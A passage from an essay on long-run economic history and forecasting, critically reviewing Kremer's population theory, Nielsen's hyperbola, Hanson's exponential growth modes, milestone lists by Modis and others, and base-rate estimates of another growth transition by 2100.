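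In many of the regional series Garfinkel gathered, population surged and then stayed flat or fell. This pattern fits eras of slowing growth, or irregular growth under a ceiling, better than it fits constant growth rates. Christiano replied that a smooth but noisy model often produces similar simulated histories. Two curves joined at a well-chosen date will fit many of those simulations, and in the regional series the date differed from region to region.

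World growth can rise smoothly even if growth in every region rises in a step, because the steps can come at different dates. Suppose five regions each jump from 0.01% to 0.06% growth a year, a thousand years apart. World growth then climbs gradually over four millennia. Industry also arrived at different dates, reaching Britain long before China. A forecaster who gives either change a single world date is simplifying a long sequence of local changes.

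Alex Lintz, who had worked with Garfinkel, tested Kremer's theory on radiocarbon data in a master's thesis. The link between more people and faster growth did not seem to hold. Population jumped a few times and otherwise stagnated, in China's case apparently for thousands of years after farming began. No clear long-run pattern appeared until the last few hundred years. Kremer had found the link in McEvedy and Jones's population estimates and in three other sets, but Lintz considers radiocarbon dates much better evidence than such guesses. Lintz wrote the thesis in a hurry and warned that some of it needed fixing, but thought the main results would probably survive.

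However, Freeman, Byers and colleagues argue in *Culture Process and the Interpretation of Radiocarbon Data* that radiocarbon dates track energy consumption better than population. This may be less of a problem for forecasts of output, since energy use is arguably closer to output than population is.

It is also unclear how often population declines followed the adoption of farming. Roe and Hinz (2024) set out to measure this worldwide in *Estimating the prevalance of post-agricultural population declines through the global radiocarbon record*, because nobody knew whether the declines were intrinsic to early agriculture or depended on local conditions. If they were intrinsic, farming looks like a one-time rise in carrying capacity, and the surge in growth that followed it gives little reason to expect lasting acceleration.

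### Kremer's isolated regions

Around 10,000 BCE, melting ice raised the seas and cut most contact between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. Kremer treated this as a natural experiment. If the regions began with similar technology and population densities, the larger ones had more potential inventors and should have advanced faster.

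By 1500, the regions' ranking by technology exactly matched their ranking by land area. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, which had cities, farming and elaborate calendars. Australia's hunter-gatherers had boomerangs and spear-throwers, which the Tasmanians lacked. The last people on Flinders Island had died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. If all rankings were equally likely, the chance of the five regions falling in order of land area would be 1 in 120, or 1 in 24 without Flinders Island.

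Kremer also calculated how densely populated each region should have been in 1500. He chose the rate of technical progress that gave the right density for the Old World and applied that rate to the other regions.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | Predicted people per km², 1500 | Estimated people per km², 1500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 (set to match) | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.056 | 0.36 |
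| Australia | 7.7 | 0.034 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.031 | 0.018–0.074 |

The predicted densities are less impressive than the ranking. The Old World figure is correct by construction, and the predictions for Australia and Tasmania are barely above the starting density of 0.031. The Americas are therefore the only test of the predicted growth, and the estimated density there is more than six times the prediction. The calculation also requires technical progress to be about six times as responsive to population as in Kremer's main regression. Starting with 10 million people instead of 4 million, and separating sub-Saharan Africa from the rest of the Old World, raises the prediction for the Americas to about 0.2. This is much closer to the estimate, but it shows how sensitive the result is to a guess about the population in 10,000 BCE.

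The odds of 1 in 120 also hold only if nothing else about a large landmass helps its inhabitants. The geographer Jared Diamond argued that Eurasia had more plants and animals worth domesticating, and that crops spread more easily along its east–west axis. *Another, Simpler Look*, a paper on the deep roots of national wealth, describes work by Olsson and Hibbs in which these advantages predict present-day incomes well. Land area could therefore matter through ecology as well as the number of inventors, and five regions are too few to separate the two effects.

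Even if Kremer is right about inventors, the ranking is also consistent with progress in steps, because larger populations might reach each breakthrough sooner. Kremer suggested that farming in the Americas may have arrived as a group of related inventions. The experiment is good evidence that population size matters over millennia, which supports the feedback behind hyperbolic growth. It cannot show whether industry was a separate transition, because the regions were back in contact before industry began.

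### Nielsen's claim that there was no takeoff

Nielsen (2016), in *Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth*, goes further than Christiano and denies that there was any takeoff to explain. When B is exactly 1, output follows a hyperbola, and one divided by output falls in a straight line. Nielsen plotted this for Maddison's world series and found a good fit from 1000 to 1955, with an explosion date of 1972. World growth slowed after 1955, before the curve reached infinity. He concluded that the Industrial Revolution had not changed the path of growth, and that growth only seems to take off because a hyperbola always looks slow for a long time and then fast.

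He is right about the illusion and right that a steep curve alone does not prove a revolution, but the straight line depends on very few early figures. Maddison has world estimates for 1000 and 1500 with nothing in between, and later ones for 1700, 1820 and 1870. A jump within one of those gaps would be hard to see. Most of the early population estimates come from McEvedy and Jones, who sometimes chose figures because they fell on a rising curve.

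The result would change if world output in 1500 were 50% higher than estimated. On Nielsen's curve, output is about $120 billion in 1000, $248 billion in 1500 and $770 billion in 1820. If it had grown at a constant rate from 1000 to 1820, it would have been $373 billion in 1500. An error of that size would be large but possible, given HYDE's margins for population alone, and it would mean that growth was steady for eight centuries and then jumped, rather than accelerating over that period.

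Maddison's estimate for 1 CE, at the start of his record, is also 77% above Nielsen's curve. For Western Europe, Nielsen fits a curve only to the data from 1500 to 1900. Maddison's estimate for 1 CE is 42% above that curve and his estimate for 1000 is 48% below it, because output fell in between. Leaving out these earlier observations, which don't fit the curve, makes growth look more regular than it was.

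Nielsen does find breaks in some regions. By his measure, growth in Africa became 4.2 times as fast around 1820, and growth in Latin America 3.9 times as fast between 1500 and 1600. He links these breaks to colonization and does not count them as takeoffs, because he defines a takeoff as a change from stagnation to growth and classes the earlier periods as slow hyperbolic growth. By that definition, almost no step could count as a takeoff. Total output also doesn't show changes in individual incomes, such as the jump in the growth of French incomes after 1820. His results are a reason not to infer a transition from a graph of world output, but not a reason to drop industry from the list of past transitions.

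### When growth began in England

England has better early records than almost anywhere else, and Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, used them to estimate productivity, meaning how much people produce from given amounts of land, labor and capital. Their method relies on the fact that land is fixed. When population falls, each worker has more land, so wages rise even if nobody has invented anything. In its simplest form:

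log wage = constant + log productivity − (land's share × log population)

The Black Death killed a large part of the population for reasons unrelated to wages, so it shows how strongly wages respond to population. Any wage change that population doesn't explain then reflects productivity. From 1300 to 1450, England's population halved and wages rose. Over the next 150 years, population recovered and wages fell. By 1630, both were almost exactly at their 1300 levels, which could not have happened if productivity had grown much in between. After that, wages and population began to rise together.

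Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity did not grow between 1250 and 1590, then grew by 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800 and 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860. The start date has stayed the same through several revisions, but the estimated growth rates have changed. The original abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021), gave 4% a decade from 1600 to 1810, followed by a rapid acceleration. A 2023 draft gave 3% and then 6%. The version published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025 again dates the start of growth to 1600, with an initial rate of 2%.

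The size of the jump around 1810 depends on how the model treats land. Steam power made production less dependent on land, and allowing for this explains much of the rise in output that would otherwise appear as a burst of productivity. The Industrial Revolution then looks more like the removal of a limit than a sudden increase in inventiveness, as in Garfinkel's argument about energy.

Other researchers date the start of growth differently. Broadberry and colleagues find slow, steady growth in British income per person from 1270, which fits continuous acceleration better. Gregory Clark's productivity series is no higher in the mid-19th century than in the 15th, a result Clark himself has found hard to explain. Wallis, Colson and Chilosi support a start around 1600, when the share of workers in farming began a long decline.

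A slow acceleration before 1600 is hard to rule out. Bouscasse and colleagues note that the growth implied by Kremer's population data for 1200 to 1500 lies within their margin of error. With land's share at one-third, that growth is about 0.2% a decade, too little to distinguish from zero. But Kremer's simplest theory, in which productivity growth is proportional to world population, predicts faster growth. Under that theory, 2% a decade after 1600 implies about 1.2% a decade in the three and a half centuries before, enough to raise English productivity by half. The estimates show no such rise. For England, this favors a change in the process that drives growth over a smooth acceleration, though one country's history can depart from the world trend for centuries.

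England's productivity growth began two centuries before the usual date for industrialization and then roughly doubled when steam power spread, so a forecaster could count one transition starting in 1600, one starting around 1800, or two. Bouscasse and colleagues also estimate that population responded so slowly to higher wages that a plague's effect took more than a century to fade by half. A few good centuries could therefore raise incomes well above their usual level before population growth brought them down again. People in 1700 would not have known whether England's growth would last or turn out to be a temporary boom, as Song China's had.

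## Extrapolating from a sequence of growth modes

A forecaster who thinks growth rose in steps can still extrapolate from history by comparing how much the economy grew between steps and how much faster it grew after each one, then assuming the next step will be similar. Hanson (1998) did this with a formal model in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* and knew of no earlier attempt. He revised the paper several times in 2000, and the two tables of modes below come from the May version.

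Hanson used 54 estimates of world product covering two million years. He took them from DeLong, except that for dates before 10,000 BCE he substituted the newer population estimates that Roodman later found no better than Deevey's.

### Adding four modes together

In Hanson's first model, the world economy is a sum of separate economies, each with its own constant growth rate. With two of them, the equation is:

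world product = a × 2^(t/230,000) + b × 2^(t/860)

Here t is time in years, and a and b are starting sizes. If a is much larger than b, the whole economy doubles about every 230,000 years until the second term catches up, and then about every 860 years. Hanson used four terms and chose their sizes and doubling times to minimize the squared errors in the logarithm of world product.

| Mode | Doubling time | Became largest | Speed-up over previous mode | Growth due to the mode, in doublings |
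|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BCE | – | 16 |
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BCE | 148-fold | 8.7 |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 267-fold | 7.5 |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | 15-fold | 3.2 |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 4-fold | More than 6.3 |

Hanson added the first row for comparison and did not include it in the fit. It is based on fossil evidence of the size of the largest animal brains.

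He had no natural interpretation for the 58-year mode. It seems to be there because the change from farming to industry was slower than a sum of two exponentials allows. When he left it out, the fit became visibly much worse.

Hanson reports an average error of 1.8% for this model and 10% for the best-fitting hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004. Four exponentials have eight fitted parameters and a simple hyperbola has only two or three, but the difference in error is large enough that the exponentials would still score better after the usual penalty for extra parameters. This comparison is less reliable, however, because the largest errors in Hanson's fit come from fluctuations lasting 500 to 1,500 years.

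### Letting a transition be gradual

Hanson's second model, which he prefers, replaces the sum with a formula that economists call a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) combination:

world product = (old^a + new^a)^(1/a)

If a is 1, the formula is again a simple sum. A larger a makes the switch sharper, and an a close to 0 makes it very gradual. The overall growth rate is a weighted average of the old and new rates, where the new rate has weight new^a / (old^a + new^a). Three modes combined with this formula fit slightly better than four modes added together, with the same number of parameters.

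| Mode | Doubling time | Became largest | Speed-up over previous mode | Growth due to the mode, in doublings | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BCE | – | 16 | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | 152-fold | 8.9 | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 246-fold | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 144-fold | More than 9.2 | 0.094 |

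The two values of a imply that the transition to farming was much faster than the transition to industry, measured in each mode's doubling times. The weight on farming's growth rate rises from 10% to 90% in about 2,400 years, which is less than three of farming's doubling times. For industry, the same change takes about 430 years, from about 1800 to 2230, which is 68 of its doubling times.

Hanson's explanation is that farming replaced hunting quickly because the two competed for land and labor, whereas industry and farming helped each other. Better farming freed workers for industry, and industrial technology improved farming.

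### How fast the next mode would be

To forecast the next doubling time, Hanson divides the current one by each past speed-up. In the model with four added modes, dividing 15 years by 267, 148, 15 and 4 gives about 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 4 years. In the CES model, dividing 6.3 years by 246, 152 and 144 gives 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks (Hanson worked from unrounded figures). He called the CES result "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

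The forecast's precision depends on how he divides up the last three centuries. The unnamed mode and industry could both belong to one long industrial transition. If they are merged, the last transition cut the doubling time from 860 years to 15, a speed-up of about 57-fold. Another speed-up of the same size would bring the doubling time to about three months.

| How industry is counted | Last speed-up | Next doubling time if it repeats |
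|---|---|---|
| Two modes, doubling every 58 and then 15 years | 4-fold | 4 years |
| One mode, doubling every 15 years | 57-fold | 3 months |
| One mode, still speeding up toward 6.3 years | 144-fold | 2.3 weeks |

All three rows describe the same industrialization. The first implies growth of about 19% a year, below Davidson's 30% threshold for explosive growth. The second implies that output would multiply about fourteenfold every year.

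Hanson has counted industry in more than one way. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), he treats it as a single mode that doubles every 15 years, about 60 times as fast as farming. He expects the next speed-up to be 60- to 250-fold, with a doubling time of a week to a month. But dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months. A current doubling time of about six years would give a range closer to his.

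### When the next mode would arrive

To date the next transition, Hanson assumes that each mode produces a similar amount of growth before the next one takes over. He measures this growth by comparing world product at the end of a mode with what the earlier modes alone would have produced. In the CES model, he also tries a second measure, the number of times a mode's own term doubles while it is the largest term.

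| Model | What repeats | Date based on earlier human modes | Date based on animal brains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four added modes | Growth due to the mode | 1963, 2032 or 2066 | 2162 |
| CES | Growth due to the mode | 1976 or 1996 | 2072 |
| CES | Doublings while the mode is largest | 2067 or 2075 | 2120 |

Three of these dates had already passed when Hanson wrote. The dates are far more spread out than the CES forecasts of the next doubling time, and counting animal brains as a mode widens the spread. Brain size doubled 16 times, nearly twice as many times as world product did during the hunting mode. In the model with four added modes, about seven extra doublings of roughly 15 years each delay the latest date by a century.

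Including brain growth can also change the conclusion. In the 2008 article, Hanson counts nine doublings for hunting, seven for farming and ten so far for industry, which makes the next transition look overdue. Comparing industry with brain growth instead gives a transition date of around 2075.

Hanson acknowledges that brain growth is not obviously growth in world product. He includes it because an economy of human-like creatures could not arise until brains reached human size. Other measures of animal evolution would be about as reasonable and would give different dates. The mass of the largest animal doubled roughly every 70 million years, or about eight times over the same period. Using body size would change the third row's date from 2120 to about 2070, in line with hunting and farming.

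Hanson's forecasts also changed as he revised the work. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (June 1998), he wrote that a new growth mode might arrive within about 50 years, with a doubling time between one month and four years. By May 2000, he had extended the arrival period to a century and shortened the doubling time to weeks.

In the December 2000 version, Hanson is more cautious about whether a new mode will come, but suggests that it could be faster. In May, he wrote that the world economy "will likely see" a dramatic change within a century, to a doubling time perhaps as short as two weeks. In the later wording quoted by Cold Takes, it "could see" such a change, with a doubling time of roughly two weeks or less. In the December abstract, he wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days.

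### What the transition would look like

In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, a 2004 essay that Hal Finney (2004) forwarded to a mailing list, Hanson expected a new growth mode within about seventy years, with a doubling time of 7 to 16 days. If the transition were as gradual as the one to industry, growth of 6% in 2040 would become 8% in 2042, 14% in 2043, 50% in 2044, 150% in 2045 and 500% in 2046. People would have perhaps five years between first noticing the change and being overwhelmed by it.

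Finney, a programmer who followed Hanson's work, pointed out a conflict with another of Hanson's essays. In that essay, Hanson concluded that the world economy is slow to absorb even widely useful technologies such as the computer, so a single new technology was unlikely to lead quickly to very fast growth.

The 2004 essay contains a partial answer. About 70% of world income pays for human labor, so a technology that replaced labor could affect growth far more than one that made energy or land cheaper. Hanson thought the most likely way to replace labor was through detailed computer simulations of human brains. Such a technology would have a larger effect than the computer had, but this does not explain why the economy would absorb it within five years.

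### An industrial era that begins in 2020

The strangest number in the CES table is the date for industry, which a March 2000 draft gave as 2019. Finney (2000) questioned that date in *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, asking whether farming really still produced more than industry. Finney also doubted that industry could keep doubling every 6.3 years when stock prices had taken 15 to 20 years to double for most of the century.

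The same day, Hanson replied that the world was still in the middle of the transition. At the midpoint, the old and new growth rates have equal weight, so growth is about half its eventual rate. An economy heading for a 6.3-year doubling time would then double about every 13 years, close to the observed 15 years.

That reply makes the model consistent with 20th-century growth. But as Hanson wrote in May, it also means the two modes can no longer be farming and industry in the ordinary sense, because much of the economy outside farming has to belong to the old mode. He suggested that the new mode might be the spread of knowledge through networks of specialists, as in science.

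The reply also means that the model predicts further acceleration. It implies average growth of about 5.4% a year between 2000 and 2019, eventually rising to nearly 12%. Actual growth was 3.7%. DeLong's allowance for better and more varied goods, if it continued at the same pace, would raise that to about 4.4%, still a point below the model's figure. The model with four added modes implies 4.6%, which is much closer. Hanson's preferred model has therefore done worse since he published it. Its forecast of a doubling time of about two weeks also starts from a 6.3-year doubling time that the world economy has never reached.

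Hanson had found a similar difference when he fitted both models to data ending in 1900. World product in DeLong's series grew 37-fold from 1900 to 2000. The four added modes predicted 35-fold growth, while the CES model predicted only 22-fold, mainly because it put the start of industry's dominance in 2060. The CES model's estimate of industry's doubling time, 6.4 years, hardly differed from the one in the later fit. Hanson concluded that the model's timing was less reliable than its growth rates. There is reason to doubt the growth rates too, because both fits gave nearly the same doubling time and the economy has not moved toward it since 2000.

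### Choosing the modes in hindsight

Two or three past speed-ups are a tiny sample, and they might be similar by chance or because of decisions Hanson made. The March 2000 draft used a record that began in 1 million BCE, and its CES model had four human modes instead of three. The earliest two modes had doubling times of about 1.4 million and 130,000 years, a speed-up of only about tenfold. If that speed-up repeated, the next doubling time would be about seven months.

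Hanson then replaced the prehistoric population estimates, and the extra mode disappeared, so the number of modes before farming depends on a few guesses about Stone Age population. In April, he announced that each mode had grown over a hundred times faster than the one before, "if we count" animal brains. This consistent pattern appeared only after he changed the oldest data and added a mode measured in different units.

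In the 2004 essay, Hanson responds to the objection that the events are picked arbitrarily from a long history of continuous change. He replies that only a handful of changes raised the growth rate for long, and that writing, cities, printing, steam engines, electricity and hundreds of other important innovations were not among them. He can therefore choose events by their lasting effect on the growth rate rather than by how important they feel.

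This is a good answer for farming and industry, if the growth data are right, but the rule leaves open how far back to go and what to measure. The same essay begins the sequence with the expansion of the universe, which has barely completed one doubling. Giving that mode the same weight as the others would undermine the claim that modes last for similar numbers of doublings. Hanson includes the universe when comparing speed-ups but excludes it when predicting how long industry will last.

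There is also little theory to explain why the pattern should repeat. Hanson suggests that a new mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. For example, farming might have needed enough hunters, and industry enough farmers. This could explain why each mode didn't start sooner, but not why the economy should double the same number of times before each new mode, or why the speed-ups should be the same size. Cold Takes also says there is no strong reason to expect a regular pattern, but that if there is one, Hanson's extrapolation is a reasonable best guess.

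### Testing the model against the Stone Age

Because the forecast may take a century to check, Hanson looked for a test in the past. In the blog post *Testing My Growth Model*, he argues that if hunting was a single mode, there should have been no separate revolution in human behavior about 50,000 years ago. Growth should have accelerated smoothly from around 100,000 years ago until farming was near full speed about 5,000 years ago, much as growth accelerated between 1600 and 1900.

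He cites archaeological research in support. In 2000, the anthropologists Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks argued that modern behavior goes back about 300,000 years in Africa. A later study of South African tools found that hunters made stone-tipped spears 200,000 years earlier than researchers had thought. Excavations at a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan uncovered objects typical of much later villages.

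If Hanson is right, language should not count as a separate transition in a forecast based on growth. But the evidence concerns when particular skills appeared, and people could have had those skills long before their population grew faster. Readers of the post also objected that he had announced the test after seeing the results, and that the case for a revolution relied more on cave paintings, sculptures and burials than on stone tools.

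The prediction also does not follow from the model Hanson fitted in 2000. In that model, the change to farming was sharp, and most of it took about 2,400 years. To be as gradual as the change to industry, relative to the doubling time of the new growth mode, it would have had to take about 60,000 years. The archaeological findings may support the general idea of a few growth modes with gradual transitions, but they count against the sharp transition in the CES table.

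### The debate over phase transitions

Metaculus' *phase transitions and agi*, an essay written for a forecasting contest, keeps Hanson's modes but drops the assumption that the next one will closely resemble the last few. It treats the length of a mode, in doublings, as a random draw from an exponential distribution with an unknown average. The evidence is that hunting lasted 8.9 doublings, farming lasted 7.5, and industry has lasted about 10 so far. With a standard prior that assumes little about the average, the probability that industry lasts at least x more doublings is:

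(26.4 / (26.4 + x))²

In the formula, 26.4 is the sum of all the doublings observed, and the exponent is the number of completed modes. The formula gives a 14% chance of a transition within two doublings, or about 40 years at the current pace, and a median of about eleven more doublings before the transition. The essay's median is about seven because it is based on a simpler assumption of a 10% chance per doubling.

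This method is much less sensitive to the choice of modes. Adding animal brains, with 16 doublings, lowers the 14% to 13% and leaves the median at about eleven. Hanson's dates change so much because he bases each one on the length of a single past mode, whereas the formula allows for wide variation from the start.

The choice of distribution matters far more. The essay also tries a Pareto distribution, which makes extremely long modes much more likely. With the same data, this gives about a 5% chance of a transition within two doublings and a median of around 175 more doublings. The essay favors the exponential version because so many doublings may be physically impossible. That reason is sensible, but it doesn't come from the historical record, which has too few completed modes to distinguish the two distributions.

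In the online debate that followed, one critic argued that the word "phase" suggested a common law behind what might be unrelated events. The author agreed that the essay's evidence did not justify the word, but replied that any forecast needs a model, and that assuming the present growth rate will continue is also a model.

Another critic had tried fitting combinations of exponentials and found that a fit to the data up to a given year predicted the next hundred years badly, and that each population needed very different settings. This critic suggested generating artificial histories from Roodman's smooth but random model and fitting Hanson's modes to them. If the modes fitted those histories as well as they fit the real one, the good fit would be no evidence that growth came in steps. The author agreed that the experiment was worth doing, but neither reported a result.

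The author and the critic also disagreed about the 2020 date, which the author attributed to industry reaching different countries at different times. The critic answered that Britain, where industry began, had grown slowly too. Estimates cited in the debate put British growth at about 0.6% a year from 1476 to 1781, already fast for a farming society, and 2% from then until the early 1900s, far below the nearly 12% in Hanson's industrial mode. The author accepted that these figures favored a smoother model and that the picture was less clear than the essay had suggested.

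### Ever faster modes also lead to infinity

If Hanson's pattern of modes continues, output reaches infinity in a finite time, even though growth within each mode is exponential. Suppose the next mode doubles output every 2.3 weeks and lasts for eight doublings, or about 18 weeks. With a further 144-fold speed-up each time, the following mode would last about a day and the one after it about ten minutes. The lengths of the modes add up to a finite total, just as the doubling times of a hyperbolic curve do.

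Over long periods, Hanson's sequence follows a hyperbolic curve, except that the growth rate rises in steps instead of continuously. On a hyperbolic curve, the number of times the growth rate doubles is B times the number of times output doubles. In the CES model, output doubled 8.9 times under hunting and 7.6 times under farming, and the growth rate doubled 7.9 and 7.2 times in the transitions that followed. That makes B about 0.9 on average, higher than Roodman's 0.55.

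Hanson argues that a world that has already seen several growth modes could plausibly see one more. He does not expect an infinite series, and argues that growth would soon reach physical limits. Even a slow new mode, with a doubling time of two years, would last only forty years if it went through twenty doublings, which is more doublings than any earlier mode had. Cold Takes concludes that growth modes and smooth acceleration both point to a dramatic speed-up this century and to physical limits not long after, though some of Hanson's dates would put those limits in the 22nd century.

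The approaches differ more in what they imply about the years before a speed-up. The slowdown since 1973 counts against a hyperbolic curve, but if modes have constant growth rates, decades of steady growth are normal and are little evidence of when the next transition will come. The slowdown also counts against Hanson's CES model, because in that model the industry mode is still speeding up.

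## Turning a count of transitions into a probability

A forecaster who distrusts both the smooth curve and Hanson's sequence of modes can still estimate the chance of another transition by 2100 from the rate of past ones. The rate is the number of past transitions divided by the length of the record. This method needs no theory of growth, but the forecaster must choose which transitions to count and what unit to measure the record in. Depending on those two choices, the estimated chance can be almost zero or more than half.

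### What belongs on the list

The shortest list contains farming and industry. Roodman writes that growth has accelerated markedly "at least twice" in the last 10,000 years, referring to these two. An event on this list must have permanently raised the growth rate of world output. Adding language requires a different criterion, because nobody can measure how language affected growth. A forecaster who includes it is counting changes in how people live or share ideas, and then needs a reason to leave out writing and printing.

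In 1947, François Meyer picked out four upswings in human development, in 4500 BCE, 550 BCE, 1100 and 1750. Roodman thinks Meyer may have been the first to describe a law of acceleration in natural and human history, but calls Meyer's explanation, which drew on Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, pseudoscientific. The gaps between the dates are about 3,950, 1,650 and 650 years, so each is about 40% as long as the one before. If the pattern continued, the next upswing would come around 2010 and the gaps would shrink to zero before 2200. But only the 1750 upswing matches a transition on the economists' list, and growth in Roodman's output series slowed soon after the 550 BCE upswing.

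In 1995, the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry named eight major transitions in the history of life. *Early evolution without a tree of life* lists them as the origins of molecules in compartments, chromosomes, DNA and protein, cells with nuclei, sex, multicellular life, colonies and human societies. According to *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions*, Szathmáry later cut the list to seven, and it still ends with human societies with language.

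Maynard Smith and Szathmáry counted a change as a transition if it met either of two criteria: it changed how living things store and transmit information, or it joined independent units into a larger one that had to reproduce as a whole. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* reports the criticism that their list therefore mixes different kinds of transition, since language meets the first criterion but not the second. Some biologists now use only the second criterion. *The Evolution of Complex Multicellularity in Land Plants* explains that this removes sex and language and leaves four uncontroversial cases.

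*On the Statistical Mechanics of Life* takes what it calls a more fine-grained view and extends the list with photosynthesis, gene regulation, neurons and the adjustable connections between neurons. The biologist Nick Lane lists ten events and the biologist Eugene Koonin lists six. The origin of cells with nuclei is the only event that appears on both of their lists and the 1995 list. None of these lists includes farming or industry.

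The longest lists come from people looking for a law of accelerating change. Modis's *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002) merged 302 dates from 13 lists of turning points since the big bang into 28 milestones. The inventor Ray Kurzweil used them in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Modis's *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (2026) has a shorter list of 14, from the domestication of fire to AI.

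| List | What qualifies | Number | Examples left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming and industry | A lasting rise in world economic growth | 2 | Language, writing, electricity |
| The same with language | A change in how people live or share ideas | 3 | Writing, printing |
| Meyer | An upswing in human development | 4 | Language, the start of farming |
| Szathmáry | A new way to store information, or a merger of independent units | 7 | Photosynthesis, farming, industry |
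| Modis (2026) | A widely acknowledged transformation of human life | 14 | Domestication of animals, antibiotics |
| Modis (2002) | A cluster of dates across 13 lists | 28 | Events that fall between clusters |

A criterion based on size has a similar problem, because someone has to choose the cutoff. The forecaster Nate Silver rates inventions on a "Technological Richter Scale". According to *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable*, only the rise of *Homo sapiens* has scored a 10, so a cutoff of 10 leaves a single event. A lower cutoff includes farming, the Industrial Revolution and the atomic bomb.

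### Why milestones crowd toward the present

Modis's 2026 list has 14 milestones over 700,000 years, six of them in roughly the last 520 years. At the average rate per calendar year for the whole list, the chance of another milestone by 2100 is 0.15%. At the rate of the last six, it is nearly 60%. Either change really has sped up that much, or people divide recent history more finely.

*Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006), a blog post about the data Modis and Kurzweil used, argues for the second explanation. Someone drawing a timeline of all history needs a scale that gives more room to recent events, so they mark 10 years ago, 100 years ago, 1,000 years ago and so on at equal distances. If they then spread events evenly along the line, each event will be the same number of times older than the one after it. The gaps between events will therefore shrink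 toward the present, in proportion to how long ago the events happened, even if history did not speed up.

The post describes a hypothetical list maker in 1600, who would have found as many momentous events in the previous century as we find in the 20th. A list maker today reduces the 16th century to "the Reformation" but lists radio, television, flight, nuclear weapons, transistors and the internet separately.

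Modis's 2026 list fits this description well. Each milestone from language to nuclear energy is 1.8 to 4 times as close to the year 2000 as the one before. The Renaissance, the printing press and the scientific method share one milestone, while the 20th century has three.

The way Modis built the 28-milestone list makes the pattern even harder to interpret. He sorted the 302 dates into time buckets that widen logarithmically going back, which he chose so that each would hold one cluster. Of the 12 lists by other people, only Carl Sagan's covered the 20th century, and Modis added his own list partly to fill that gap. He then assumed that all milestones were equally important and measured the complexity each one added as a constant divided by the time until the next, so measured complexity rises whenever the milestones get closer together.

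Different curves can fit these milestones closely and still give different forecasts. Modis preferred a logistic curve, on which the rate of change peaked around 1990. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, fitted a hyperbola to the same list with an R² of 0.999. That curve reaches an infinite rate of change in 2029. A list by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov gave 2027. Korotayev read these dates as a likely turning point after which change would slow, not as a forecast of an explosion.

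On Korotayev's curve, the gap between milestones is proportional to the time left until 2029. For most of history, that time is nearly the same as the time before the present, so the curve closely matches the pattern the blog post derives from events spaced evenly on a logarithmic timeline. We therefore cannot use the curve's excellent fit to determine whether the acceleration comes from history or from how the list makers chose milestones.

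New dates are a better test of Modis's trend. An exponential version predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but his update to *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* reported that none had appeared. The logistic version predicted the next one around 2033. He has since added AI to the list with a date of 2023, ten years earlier than the logistic forecast, and in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) he expects another milestone in 2050–2052. Because he decides what counts as a milestone, a forecast of the next one is hard to prove wrong.

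The acceleration may still be real. According to the blog post, population growth explains much of it over the last two thousand years, since more people make more breakthroughs. If so, calendar years may be the wrong unit for measuring the record.

### Two transitions on two clocks

The probabilities in the next two tables are original calculations from Roodman's output series, not published estimates. They assume that transitions arrive at random, at a constant average rate. The chance of at least one more is then:

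1 − e^(−k × x / n)

Here k is the number of past transitions, n is the length of the record, and x is the length of the forecast period in the same unit.

If we count farming and industry as two transitions in 12,000 years, the average rate is one per 6,000 years. At that rate, we should expect 0.0125 transitions in the 75 years from the start of 2026 to the end of 2100, which gives a probability of about 1%.

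We can also measure the same record in doublings of output. Roodman's series contains about 15.5 doublings. If growth stays at 3% a year, output will double about 3.2 times by 2100. At two transitions per 15.5 doublings, we should expect 0.41 transitions in that time, which gives a 34% probability of at least one.

| Transitions counted | Chance of another by 2100, calendar clock | Chance of another by 2100, output clock |
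|---|---|---|
| 1 (industry) | 0.6% | 19% |
| 2 (farming and industry) | 1.2% | 34% |
| 3 (farming, and industry split into changes around 1600 and 1800) | 1.9% | 46% |
| 4 (Meyer's upswings) | 2.5% | 56% |

With two transitions, switching the clock from years to doublings multiplies the probability by 27, while raising the count from one transition to four multiplies it by at most four. The clocks differ so much because the period since 1820 makes up less than 2% of the record in years but contains 6.6 of its 15.5 doublings.

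The calendar clock would suit events that don't depend on human activity, such as asteroid strikes. But farming and industry came from people trying things, and far more people are trying more things now. Davidson (2021) makes this argument about inventions in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*. Technology advances much faster today than in ancient times, so a year in 3000 BCE should count for less than a year now.

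The output clock has faults too. It counts every doubling equally, including those that come from poorer countries adopting existing technology, which may do little to bring a new transition closer. It also makes the forecast depend on ordinary growth. If growth slows to 2% a year, the probability of a transition falls from 34% to 24%, and if growth stopped, the probability would be zero however much research people did. The output clock is still better than the calendar clock, because its faults are a matter of degree, whereas the calendar clock counts the last two centuries as almost no evidence.

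With either clock, we can estimate the chance of another transition of any kind, but not how fast the economy would grow afterwards. Hanson tried to estimate that growth rate from the speed-ups between modes.

### Starting the clock at a transition

The 34% is biased upward. The record starts in 10,000 BCE largely because farming began around then, so farming was certain to be in it and is not evidence of how often transitions occur after that date.

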